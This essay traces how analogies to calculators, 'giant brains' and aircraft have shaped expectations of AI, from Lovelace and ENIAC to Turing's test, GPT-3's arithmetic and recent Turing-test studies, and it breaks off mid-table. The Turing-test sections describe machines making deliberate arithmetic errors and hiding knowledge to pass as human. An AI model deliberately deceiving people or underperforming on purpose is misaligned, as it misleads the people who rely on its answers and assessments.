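# How analogies to other technologies shape expectations about AI capabilities

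## What an analogy does when it is applied to a new technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems change quickly, and few of the people who have to assess them, such as ministers, investors, judges and head teachers, can examine one for themselves. So they often reason from a technology they already know, such as the calculator, the aeroplane, the electric motor or the atomic bomb, and expect what was true of that technology to be true of AI.

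In an analogy, the familiar technology is the source and the thing in question, here AI, is the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion. The source resembles the target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, but the reasoning sometimes leads to useful discoveries. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

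### What carries over from source to target

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner explains how an analogy gets from its premises to its conclusion. She divides what a person knows about a source into objects, attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to one object (the sun is yellow), and a relation holds between two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). Higher-order relations connect other relations (the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve).

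In the old comparison of the atom with the solar system, the hearer first pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. The hearer then drops the attributes of the sun and planets, such as the sun's yellow color, but keeps the relations between them, so "the planet revolves around the sun" becomes "the electron revolves around the nucleus". In symbols, if the objects $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the source correspond to $t_1$ and $t_2$ in the target, then $R(b_1, b_2)$ becomes $R(t_1, t_2)$.

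Not every relation makes the journey. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter, yet people carry only the first of these over to the atom. Gentner's explanation is a principle she calls systematicity: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit hang together in one set of equations,

$$F = \frac{G\,m_s m_p}{R^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s,$$

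where $F$ is the force between sun and planet, $m_s$ and $m_p$ are their masses, $a_s$ and $a_p$ their accelerations, $R$ the distance between them and $G$ the gravitational constant. Change one quantity and others have to change with it. Temperature appears nowhere in the equations. The atom obeys equations of the same form, with electric charges where the force law for gravity has masses.

Gentner found support for the theory by asking people to write down what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant to them. Judges classified each statement as describing an attribute or a relation. More statements described relations than attributes, and people gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most about relations. Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy* that researchers generally agree that mapping works by aligning relations.

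This theory describes how people interpret an analogy, and a well-structured analogy can still mislead. The Stanford entry repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, share the same logical properties. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do the same, because the shared structure has nothing to do with why swans flock. Gentner therefore treats evaluation as a separate step. The inference must fit the mapping and must not contradict what people already know about the target, and it should be relevant to any goal they have.

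The best source for an analogy may also never come to mind. Trench and Minervino (2015), whose experiment Gentner describes, asked people to argue a case by analogy in situations that matched the plots of popular films they had seen. 70% of participants used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Films are very different from technology policy, and experts are better at recalling purely relational matches in their own field. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the first comparison that comes to mind. A chatbot looks like a person typing, but that resemblance alone is not evidence that its successes and mistakes have the same causes as a person's.

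### Known similarities, known differences and the features nobody has checked

The philosopher Mary Hesse supplied a way to keep the books on a comparison. Her positive analogy consists of the features that source and target are known to share, her negative analogy of the known differences, and her neutral analogy of the features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* credits the distinction to her; the encyclopedia's entry on analogy finds the terms already in Keynes in 1921.)

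Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets illustrates this division. The positive analogy is that the planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Life is in the neutral class, and Reid concluded that it might well be another similarity. Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because it claimed so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it, arguing that people knew almost nothing about the planetary conditions that might matter.

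An analogy's early success does not show whether its neutral features will turn out to be positive or negative either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bohr's model of the atom, which fitted hydrogen well. When physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, features that had been neutral turned out to be negative. Unlike atoms, AI systems keep changing as engineers work on them. A difference that was real in one year's systems may be gone from the next year's, so negative features need to be recorded with a date.

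Hesse required a causal connection between the known similarities and the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this too strict and cites Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he thought it might attract lightning too. He had no causal account, but the similarities were reason enough for a test, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The same entry distinguishes two senses of "plausible", since a claim may have some degree of probability or may merely deserve investigation. Franklin's analogy showed only that his claim deserved investigation. It is easy to treat such a claim as probable, particularly with AI, where the experiment may take years and the decision is due now.

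### Six kinds of expectation

Comparisons with older technologies lead people to expect six rather different things of AI.

1. That something is possible. One working example is enough to show that nature permits a result, as birds showed for flight.
2. How engineers will build it. Here the inner workings of the source matter. Some nineteenth-century physicists took atoms to vibrate like tuning forks and searched the light they emit for harmonic patterns, until quantum theory provided an entirely different explanation.
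3. When it will arrive. This needs a source whose pace had the same causes, such as the money available or the time each trial takes.
4. Which skills it will have, and which it will lack.
5. How dangerous it is. Early debates about nanotechnology drew on asbestos and on genetically modified organisms, two sources with a reputation for harm.
6. What rules suit it. People who call data "the new oil" treat it as a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it. Those who compare it with labour assign it to the people who generate it.

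A comparison can be useful for one of these and useless for another. Birds were excellent evidence that heavy things can fly, but no evidence of when people would. Much of the trouble with technological analogies comes from people trusting a comparison on one kind of claim because it was right about another.

Checking expectations about skills and dates requires a few terms. A capability profile lists a system's level of performance skill by skill, showing differences that a single overall score would hide. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and that developers usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. A neural network is a program with a great many adjustable numbers, which its developers set by training it on data. A frontier model is one of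 the most capable AI models at a given date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, so a forecast of it means little unless the forecaster specifies which one it uses.

Some of these words are themselves comparisons. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) points out that the term "AI" already relies on a metaphor, the human quality of intelligence. Anyone who takes the metaphor literally will expect AI to have the same pattern of abilities as a person, who can do the easy problems if they can do the hard ones.

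### Fifty-five comparisons, and where they have an effect

Older machines are only a small part of what people compare AI with. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI from expert, political and public debate. His Institute for Law & AI review, *AI is Like…*, sorts them into five groups.

| Group | What the comparison is about | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | brain, black box, organism, alien |
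| Operation | How AI works | evolutionary process, agent, "autocomplete on steroids" |
| Relation | How people stand towards AI | tool, animal, slave, mirror |
| Function | What people use AI for | adviser, judge, weapon, "the new electricity" |
| Impact | Unintended risks and side-effects | pollutant, revolutionary technology |

The list also includes "frontier model", under "relation". Maas reads "frontier" as suggesting both danger and opportunity, and perhaps a wild space with little organised oversight. The comparisons describe AI in different ways. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts "black box", which implies that nobody can understand how a system works, with "organism", which implies that researchers can discover how it develops and works.

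Maas distinguishes five stages at which an analogy can affect a technology and the response to it, the earliest of which is invention. In the early 2000s, after General Motors had cancelled its electric car, the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric vehicles. In the Soviet Union of the early 1950s, by contrast, ideologues denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Philosophers rejected the comparison between humans and machines, and scientists came to regard computers only as tools to think with.

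At the second stage, research into a technology's effects, an analogy influences which disciplines take an interest. Lawyers, for example, were drawn to study software code because it resembles legal text. At the third stage, the political agenda, campaigners who stressed visceral injuries won support for bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but they had less success with the same approach to "killer robots".

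The fourth stage is policymaking. A government that classes AI systems as products will apply product-safety law, which can miss risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer harms. The last stage is legislation and the courts. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders compared the programs to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture and keeps no copy. The choice of analogy bears directly on whether training infringes copyright.

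Each of these cases is a single history, and in most of them the metaphor was only one of several influences. Cybernetics was attacked in a wider anti-American campaign that also hit genetics and linguistics, so it is hard to say how much the man-machine comparison mattered by itself. Experiments that vary only the wording can better isolate a framing effect, which is a change in judgement caused by how someone presents a matter. Maas's cases do establish that people used these metaphors where the decisions were made, and in the copyright suits each side picked the comparison that helped it.

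Maas holds that a metaphor cannot be wrong in itself, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This view is reasonable for the sixth kind of expectation, where people want different things from a rule, but less convincing for the first four. Someone who infers from an older technology that AI will lack a certain skill, or will take fifty years to acquire it, has made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

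### Three questions for any comparison

Three questions are enough to test most technological analogies:

1. Which feature of the source produces the conclusion?
2. Does AI share that feature?
3. Would an equally apt source lead to the opposite answer?

Question 1 excludes irrelevant resemblances, such as the shape of a battery when someone compares it with a reservoir. Answering Question 2 either moves the one feature that matters out of Hesse's neutral class or shows that it still belongs there. Question 3 limits the freedom to choose the source of the analogy. Maas similarly recommends asking what other metaphors a speaker could have chosen for the same features.

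In the 1990s, American politicians and journalists often called the internet the "information superhighway". The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Maas quotes, observes that the name emphasizes speed and commerce and implies nationally funded infrastructure under federal regulation.

Comparing the internet to a highway suggests a federal programme because a public authority plans and pays for a trunk road, which is an expensive, fixed structure that crosses many jurisdictions. A highway's speed does not support that conclusion, since many fast things need no federal programme. The internet shared only some of the relevant features. Its long-distance lines were expensive and fixed, and federal agencies had paid for some of the early ones. But private firms came to own most of the network, and people could add pages and services at the ends of the lines without a planner's permission.

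The superhighway analogy holds up poorly against its rivals. According to Crootof, "World Wide Web" suggests a structure that grew organically from linked individual nodes and is presumably beyond regulation. That analogy fits the internet at least as well as the road does, but suggests the opposite conclusion about regulation. "Cyberspace" is even more awkward because it supports both conclusions. It can be understood as a separate new frontier or as another territory under property rules and state control. The US military treated it as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, a view that supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

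So the road comparison gave some support to public funding for cables, but almost none to federal control of what people published over them. The argument for control depended on the internet being centrally planned like the highway, which it was not.

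## Calculating machines and "giant brains": good at sums, bad at conversation

Unlike the superhighway analogy, which misled people about rules, comparisons with calculating machines have mostly misled them about skills. These comparisons start with a computer that nobody finished building.

### Lovelace and the loom

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer, in the 1830s. *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq.* is the classic account of it. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published the article in 1842, and Ada Lovelace translated it the following year and added her own notes.

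Lovelace compared the engine with the Jacquard loom, which wove patterned cloth using punched cards. A weaver could change the pattern by changing the cards, without altering the loom. The engine, she wrote, "weaves algebraical patterns just as the Jacquard-loom weaves flowers and leaves". The analogy was unusually safe because Babbage had copied the punched cards from the loom. Lovelace also saw that the cards determine the operations but not what the machine operates on. She thought the engine might compose music of any complexity if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form.

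But a loom does not design the flowers it weaves, and Lovelace warned against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing and then undervalue it once it disappoints them.

Lovelace's limit depends on how much people know how to order the engine to do. Menabrea had opened the article by dividing mathematical work into a part that follows "precise and invariable laws", which machinery can do, and a part that needs reasoning. A century later the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace was describing the machines of her day. On that reading, she had no evidence that the engine could learn or think for itself, but she did not claim that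 no machine ever would.

### "Giant brains" and fast arithmetic

Most Americans first heard of electronic computers in February 1946, when the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia showed ENIAC to the press. ENIAC weighed 30 tons and contained more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, the glass valves that did its switching. At the demonstration it added 5,000 numbers in a second. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would spend 30 seconds in the air. People doing the same calculation by hand took three days.

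Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, analysed the headlines of 48 newspaper and journal articles from 1946 and 1947. "Brain" and "robot" came up repeatedly, and one Philadelphia paper announced a 30-ton brain that "Thinks Faster than Einstein". A contributor to the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, found "giant brain" in a *New York Times* headline of August 1947. Berkeley (1949) used the phrase in the title of a popular book, *Giant brains; or, Machines that think*. He meant the comparison seriously, describing the machines as similar to a brain made of "hardware and wire instead of flesh and nerves" (quoted in *This Day In Information*, 2010). Yet his chapter titles praise them for the strengths of a calculator, namely speed and giving no wrong results.

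The people who built computers disliked the phrase. When the London *Times* called ENIAC an electronic brain, Hartree wrote to the editor to object. John Mauchly, ENIAC's co-inventor, told reporters that the machine spared scientists the drudgery of long calculations and did not replace original thinking. Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, later recalled giving the standard reply that computers only did arithmetic, very fast.

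The brain comparison misled people because it led them to assume abilities that nobody had demonstrated. A person who could calculate a shell's path in 20 seconds would be a prodigy and could manage easier things too, so it was natural to expect the same of ENIAC. A March 1946 cartoon showed government officials standing in front of it, waiting for an answer to a dispute over prices and wages. The image of a self-sufficient brain also hid the people who programmed the machine. IEEE Spectrum describes how the six women who operated ENIAC stayed out of view when the press came. According to the historian Charles Yood, whose work Penn State reports, the metaphor also fed fears about jobs, which the business-machine industry fought with a publicity campaign and testimony before Congress. The industry therefore had a commercial reason to play down what its machines could do.

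Martin blames the headlines for decades of inflated expectations, followed by disillusionment. This sequence fits Lovelace's warning, and surveys between 1963 and 1991 found that many people still regarded computers as "awesome thinking machines". But the surveys cannot isolate the effect of the headlines, because the same people had also seen thinking machines in films and science fiction.

"Only fast arithmetic" was a fair description of what ENIAC did in 1946, but a bad guide to what computers could do. Mauchly wrote to a school pupil that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". But Lovelace had already listed algebraic signs among the things the Analytical Engine could handle. ENIAC did arithmetic because the army had paid for tables of shell trajectories. Turing explained that digital computers are universal machines, meaning that one with enough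 storage, enough time and the right program can mimic any machine that moves in steps between definite states. A computer's abilities therefore depend largely on which programs people can find for it.

### The Niagara calculation

Taking the brain comparison literally could also make people too sceptical. Armer gave the example of a 1954 article whose writer estimated the size of a mechanical brain from its vacuum tubes and concluded that it would need Niagara Falls for power and cooling.

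ENIAC's own figures show how such a sum works. It drew 174,000 watts, or about 10 watts for each tube. If one tube stands in for each nerve cell, and a brain has ten billion cells (a common estimate at the time), the machine needs

$$10^{10} \text{ tubes} \times 10 \text{ W} = 10^{11} \text{ W},$$

which is 100 gigawatts, far more than Niagara can supply. The multiplication is correct. The conclusion depends on two assumptions, that a machine needs one component per nerve cell and that the component will always be a vacuum tube. By 1954 the second was already doubtful, since Bell Laboratories had demonstrated the transistor in 1947. Small LLMs now hold a conversation on a laptop.

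Four years before that article, Turing had asked the better question of how much a machine would have to store to hold a convincing conversation, whatever it was made of. He guessed that $10^9$ binary digits would be enough, or about half the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by his own count. This was probably too low, since LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model that later did well in a version of his test, has 405 billion adjustable numbers and takes up several thousand times as much storage. But because his estimate was in binary digits, it still made sense after computers stopped using vacuum tubes. Brains and computers both use electricity, but Turing called this similarity superficial because Babbage's engine used none. He recommended looking for "mathematical analogies of function", much as Gentner would later give relations more weight than attributes.

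### Why there were rules for sums and none for talk

In 1950 a "computer" could still be a person who calculated for a living. Such a person, Turing wrote, follows fixed rules and has no authority to depart from them, and the digital computer was designed to take over that job. Clerks already had complete written rules for arithmetic, so programmers could copy them. To add two numbers, start from the right and apply the same two steps to every column:

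$$s_k = (a_k + b_k + c_k) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{k+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_k + b_k + c_k}{10} \right\rfloor .$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two digits in column $k$, $c_k$ is the carry into that column (zero at the start), $s_k$ is the digit to write down, and $c_{k+1}$ is the carry into the next column. The rule works for every pair of whole numbers, including pairs nobody has ever added.

Nobody had rules like that for conversation. Turing agreed that people cannot write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, which might show red and green together. His imaginary oral examination on a sonnet shows how quickly talk gets out of hand. The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do in place of "a summer's day", and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The candidate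 answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. A programmer would have had to foresee all of this, and the next question too. (Roboticists later met a similar reversal of easy and hard in seeing and moving, known as Moravec's paradox.)

Turing's imitation game tests a machine through conversation. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and has to decide which is which. Turing first described the game with a man pretending to be a woman, then put the machine in the man's place. The game allows questions on almost any subject, though some critics have compared it to judging aircraft by whether they pass for birds. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

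Turing also saw that skill at sums would give the machine away. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for 34957 plus 70764 and after 30 seconds gets the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721. A person would get the wrong one by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine built for the game would introduce such errors on purpose.

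ELIZA, the best-known early attempt at machine conversation, shows how little could be done with written rules. Weizenbaum (1966) describes a program that scans a sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence according to a template and fits the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA can find "you" and "me", keep the words between them and return "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works the same way for any verb, because the program has no information about what "hate" means. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

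Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, and so supplies the understanding that ELIZA lacks. ELIZA could seem sympathetic for a few lines, but it could not have passed Turing's examination on the sonnet.

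Decades later, sceptics could still point to this failure. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, a New Atlantis essay from before LLMs, argues that the sign of thinking is a responsive answer that does more than rearrange the questioner's words, and that no computer had come anywhere near giving one. This was a reasonable description of the programs of the time.

### A fluent machine that could not multiply

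In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, an LLM that reversed the old pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that people could barely tell its short news articles from human ones. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error, but it got fewer than one in ten five-digit additions and only 29% of two-digit multiplications right, problems that a 1970s pocket calculator could solve easily.

The explanation lies in how GPT-3 was made. Its developers trained a network of 175 billion adjustable numbers on a vast quantity of text, without giving it rules for talking or multiplying. The text contained many kinds of conversation, so the network picked up regularities that no programmer could have listed. The text also contained "7 × 8 = 56" many times, but most longer multiplications appeared rarely or never.

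Take 347 × 268. On paper it goes like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
347 \times 8 &= 2{,}776\\
347 \times 60 &= 20{,}820\\
347 \times 200 &= 69{,}400\\
\text{total} &= 92{,}996
\end{aligned}
$$

A person adds up the columns from right to left, carrying as they go, but a model that answers at once has to write the leftmost digit first. Here the 9 at the front depends on a carry out of the thousands column, and the 2 after it on a carry out of the hundreds, so the network has to work out both carries before it writes the first digit. Some of the answer is easy to get by other means, since a rough estimate gives its size and 7 × 8 gives its last digit. A guess tends to go wrong in the middle digits, so a typical mistake might be 92,796, which looks plausible.

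The processor running GPT-3 multiplies reliably, billions of times a second, but it is multiplying the network's internal numbers and is never instructed to multiply 347 by 268. Turing distinguished an "error of functioning", a fault that makes the machine depart from its design, from an "error of conclusion", a false statement from a machine that is working properly. GPT-3's wrong products were errors of conclusion. Turing expected such errors from machines that learn, because learnt processes never give complete certainty of result.

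Writing out the working helps the model a great deal. If it first produces the three partial products, each step is short and resembles many examples in its training text, and the written lines store the intermediate results, as paper does for a clerk. Errors can still build up. If a calculation takes $n$ steps and each is independently correct with probability $p$, the whole calculation is correct with probability $p^n$. For twenty steps at 99%, that is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. Longer calculations therefore need either very reliable steps or a way to catch mistakes.

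A calculator tool removes the problem. The model writes the expression "347 × 268", an ordinary program works it out by fixed rules, and the result goes back into the model's text. The model can still set up the wrong calculation. Mauchly had told his young correspondent that some person must know which arithmetic the machine should carry out, and an LLM with a calculator now does much of that person's work.

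### Both skills since 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version of Turing's game with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human, across 1,023 games.

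| Machine | Overall | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With it, GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it was up against. Turing set a lower bar, asking only that interrogators be wrong at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met it overall even without the persona, about 25 years later than he expected, and ELIZA missed it by only seven percentage points.

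ELIZA's score is a reason not to conclude too much from five minutes of chat. The median game had eight messages, and interrogators mostly made small talk. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators' verdicts were among the more accurate when they judged a witness human for not knowing something, so a model has to hide what it knows to pass as human, just as Turing's machine had to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. The persona probably helps as the therapist's role helped ELIZA, by making it plausible for the machine to say little.

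*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), which faults an earlier two-party study by the same pair, argues that a machine should never outperform people at being human and that a perfect imitation would score 50%. On this view, a score of 73% means the model fit the interrogators' idea of a person better than actual people did. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) argues that nobody has ever run a real Turing test, because Turing ruled out machines specially prepared for it. Giving a model a persona prompt is a form of preparation.

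The result does not seem to depend on English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the model. Judges were right in 47% of their final verdicts, wrong in 44% and undecided in the rest, but 36 games were too few to rule out a moderate ability to spot the machine. Together, the studies establish that LLMs can pass for people in short, casual exchanges, but not how they would do against an expert who had a whole afternoon to question them.

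In mathematics the change has been even faster. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, and the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem no AI had solved before. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in June 2026 and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but those changes cannot account for a rise of that size.

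High scores on these research-level problems do not make a model as dependable as a calculator. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The program that checks them is the kind Lovelace described, which follows the rules people have given it. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

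### How far "good at sums" could take anyone

"Computers are good at sums" was true of machines that followed rules written by people, and it is still true of such programs, including the calculator an LLM can call. But many people concluded that anything running on a computer would be exact at arithmetic and incapable of conversation. GPT-3 could hold a conversation and made mistakes in arithmetic, even though it ran on digital hardware as exact as a calculator's. Earlier machines were good at arithmetic and bad at conversation because they relied on written rules, which are not the source of an LLM's skills.

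Turing described this mistake in 1950. People see thousands of machines, each ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The opposite claim, that language models cannot do arithmetic, became outdated in the same way, but much faster. It described a 2020 model answering in one go without a calculator well enough, but it was a poor basis for predicting what models would do six years later.

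## Birds and aircraft: must a thinking machine copy the brain?

The complaint that Turing's test is like judging aircraft by whether they pass for birds belongs to a longer argument, which AI researchers have used since the 1960s:

1. Aircraft fly, although they do not flap their wings.
2. So whether something flies depends on what it achieves, such as staying up and going where the pilot wants, and not on how it does it.
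3. Thinking is like flying in this respect.
4. So a machine could be intelligent without working like a brain.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which people who use it often leave out. The conclusion is only that such a machine is possible. Several people who used the argument wanted the stronger conclusion that engineers who copy nature are wasting their time, but that is a claim about how to build things and needs separate evidence.

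"Copying" can also mean either reproducing how a brain works inside, for example by building something like nerve cells, or reproducing what people say and do, by any mechanism. Writers on the flight analogy criticized both, often without separating them, and the two approaches have since had very different results.

### Who used the argument, and what for

At first the argument was a defence against people who denied that machines could think. Paul Armer's RAND paper of the early 1960s, *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, was an attempt to make researchers and the public more open to the idea. Sceptics kept naming things that people could do and computers could not. Armer answered that a plane need not land in a tree to count as flying. (He thought of thinking as having many dimensions, so that a machine could be ahead of people on some and behind on others.)

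In *Artificial Intelligence: Building Birds out of Beer Cans*, Yazdani and Whitby (1987) argued against the philosopher John Searle. Their title probably alludes to his BBC radio lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (1984). Searle attacked the view that a mind is a computer program. If that view were right, according to the radio series *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, a mind could run on any suitable computer, including one made of carefully arranged beer cans. Yazdani and Whitby did not find this absurd. They compared intelligent objects with flying objects and wanted AI to become a science like aerodynamics, with general laws covering both people and machines.

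*Artificial Flight and Other Myths*, a 2010 satire from the webcomic Dresden Codak, uses the bird analogy to mock people who write human features into the definition of intelligence and then announce that machines lack it. Its narrator, Professor Roger Puffin, defines flight as "powered, feathered locomotion through the air through the use of flapping wings", which rules out bats and insects. To pass his "Tern Test", an artificial flier would have to convince an average bird that it was a bird, and even then it might be only a "hollow doll" with the appearance of flight. The joke relies on readers already agreeing about what flying is. Because they lack the same agreement about thinking, the satire makes step 3 vivid without giving a reason to believe it.

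Maurice Wilkes, who built the early Cambridge computer EDSAC, directed the argument at engineers in his Turing Award lecture, *Computers Then and Now* (1967). He was discussing machines that assemble products automatically. He said that engineers who look to animals for inspiration have usually gone wrong, as the early flapping-wing aircraft showed, because animals and machines consist of different materials and work on different principles. His argument was about mechanism, not about whether a machine should talk like a person.

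By the 1990s critics were attacking Turing's test itself. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) complained that an all-or-nothing test gives researchers no way to measure partial progress and makes useful programs look like failures. Their example was the expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge in a narrow field. People called these systems "brittle" because they worked only in the field they were built for, a limit that people accept in most machines. Hayes and Ford said they looked forward to owning several "idiot savants", for jobs such as mowing the lawn and preparing tax returns. Making such a machine hide its inhuman talents to pass for a person would be like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They wanted AI to amplify human thought as hydraulic power amplifies muscle.

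Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, wanted the same change and drew attention to tasks with no natural counterpart. For example, engineers use their knowledge of flight to control a spacecraft's re-entry, which no bird does. He expected many of the best uses of AI to be in tasks of this kind. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons. They use the comparison to steer students towards general principles of rational action and away from duplicating a human being.

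### Searle's reply

Searle's best-known argument gives a reason to reject step 3. In the thought experiment, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he sits alone in a room while people slip Chinese characters under the door. He knows no Chinese, but he follows a program, a set of instructions for handling the symbols, and sends out suitable replies, so the people outside believe that someone in the room speaks Chinese. Searle concludes that running the right program can make a computer appear to understand language without giving it any real understanding. His reason, which Futurism's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes from a talk at Google, is that computation is "defined purely formally or syntactically", by the shapes of symbols and not by what they mean.

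Applied to aircraft, the objection is that flying is entirely a matter of performance, while understanding may not be. A plane that has carried its passengers across the Atlantic can't have only seemed to fly, but a machine could, at least in Searle's view, only seem to understand a question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a similar contrast in Searle's own terms: a computer can usefully simulate the mind, just as it can simulate the weather, but its seeming thought is only "as-if". On this view, a talking computer is like a flight simulator, which can reproduce every reading on a pilot's instruments without leaving the ground.

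Some philosophers answer Searle with the "systems reply", which holds that although the man in the room does not understand Chinese, the whole system of man, instructions and notes does. Similarly, no single part of an airliner can fly, but the whole airliner can. Searle responded that the man could memorise the instructions, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. This usually persuades people who think understanding involves more than being able to use a language properly, but not those who think that ability is all it takes. The flight analogy cannot settle the disagreement, because using it means assuming one side's answer.

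The objection matters less to expectations about what AI can do than it may seem, because it assumes that the room gives good answers. If Searle is right, a machine could reply as well as any native speaker and still understand nothing, so his argument gives no grounds for predicting that a machine will reply badly. People sometimes confuse the two claims. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb says of neural networks that "They do not understand anything." He may mean that nothing goes on inside them of the kind that goes on in people, which no exam result could disprove, or that they will fail at tasks that call for understanding, which anyone can test.

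Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, accepts the argument but raises a different worry. Flight is governed by physical laws that engineers know well, whereas intelligence is bound up with goals and values. A passenger does not mind that a plane flies unlike a bird as long as it arrives, but someone who depends on a machine's judgement in a hospital or a court may well mind if it reaches its decisions in a way that people cannot follow. This is a reason to want some resemblance to people even where performance does not require it, though it does not count against the claim that such a machine is possible.

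### What the inventors of aircraft took from birds

The stronger claim, that copying nature is a mistake, depends on a story about how people learned to fly. In the usual version, inventors tried for centuries to fly by flapping wings and failed, until the Wright brothers stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. Russell and Norvig tell it this way, and Hayes and Ford say that progress came once engineers stopped trying to imitate nature.

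The story is partly true. The Wrights did not try to fly like birds. Hayes and Ford describe how the brothers separated the problem into power-to-weight ratio, lift, stability and steering, then solved each in turn with equipment such as box kites and launch catapults. Whitby adds that the brothers worked out why earlier experimenters had succeeded or failed and, unlike most of their rivals, saw that a pilot would have to control the machine as well as get it off the ground.

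But they and their predecessors also watched birds closely. Whitby, who uses the story to argue against imitation, concedes that many serious pioneers studied bird flight in detail, above all the German glider builder Otto Lilienthal. Hayes and Ford themselves say that Lilienthal clearly based his wings and tails on bird anatomy.

Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* mostly lists the ways the bird model harmed aircraft design, but its examples are mixed.

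| Problem | What designers took from birds | Did it work? | What replaced it |
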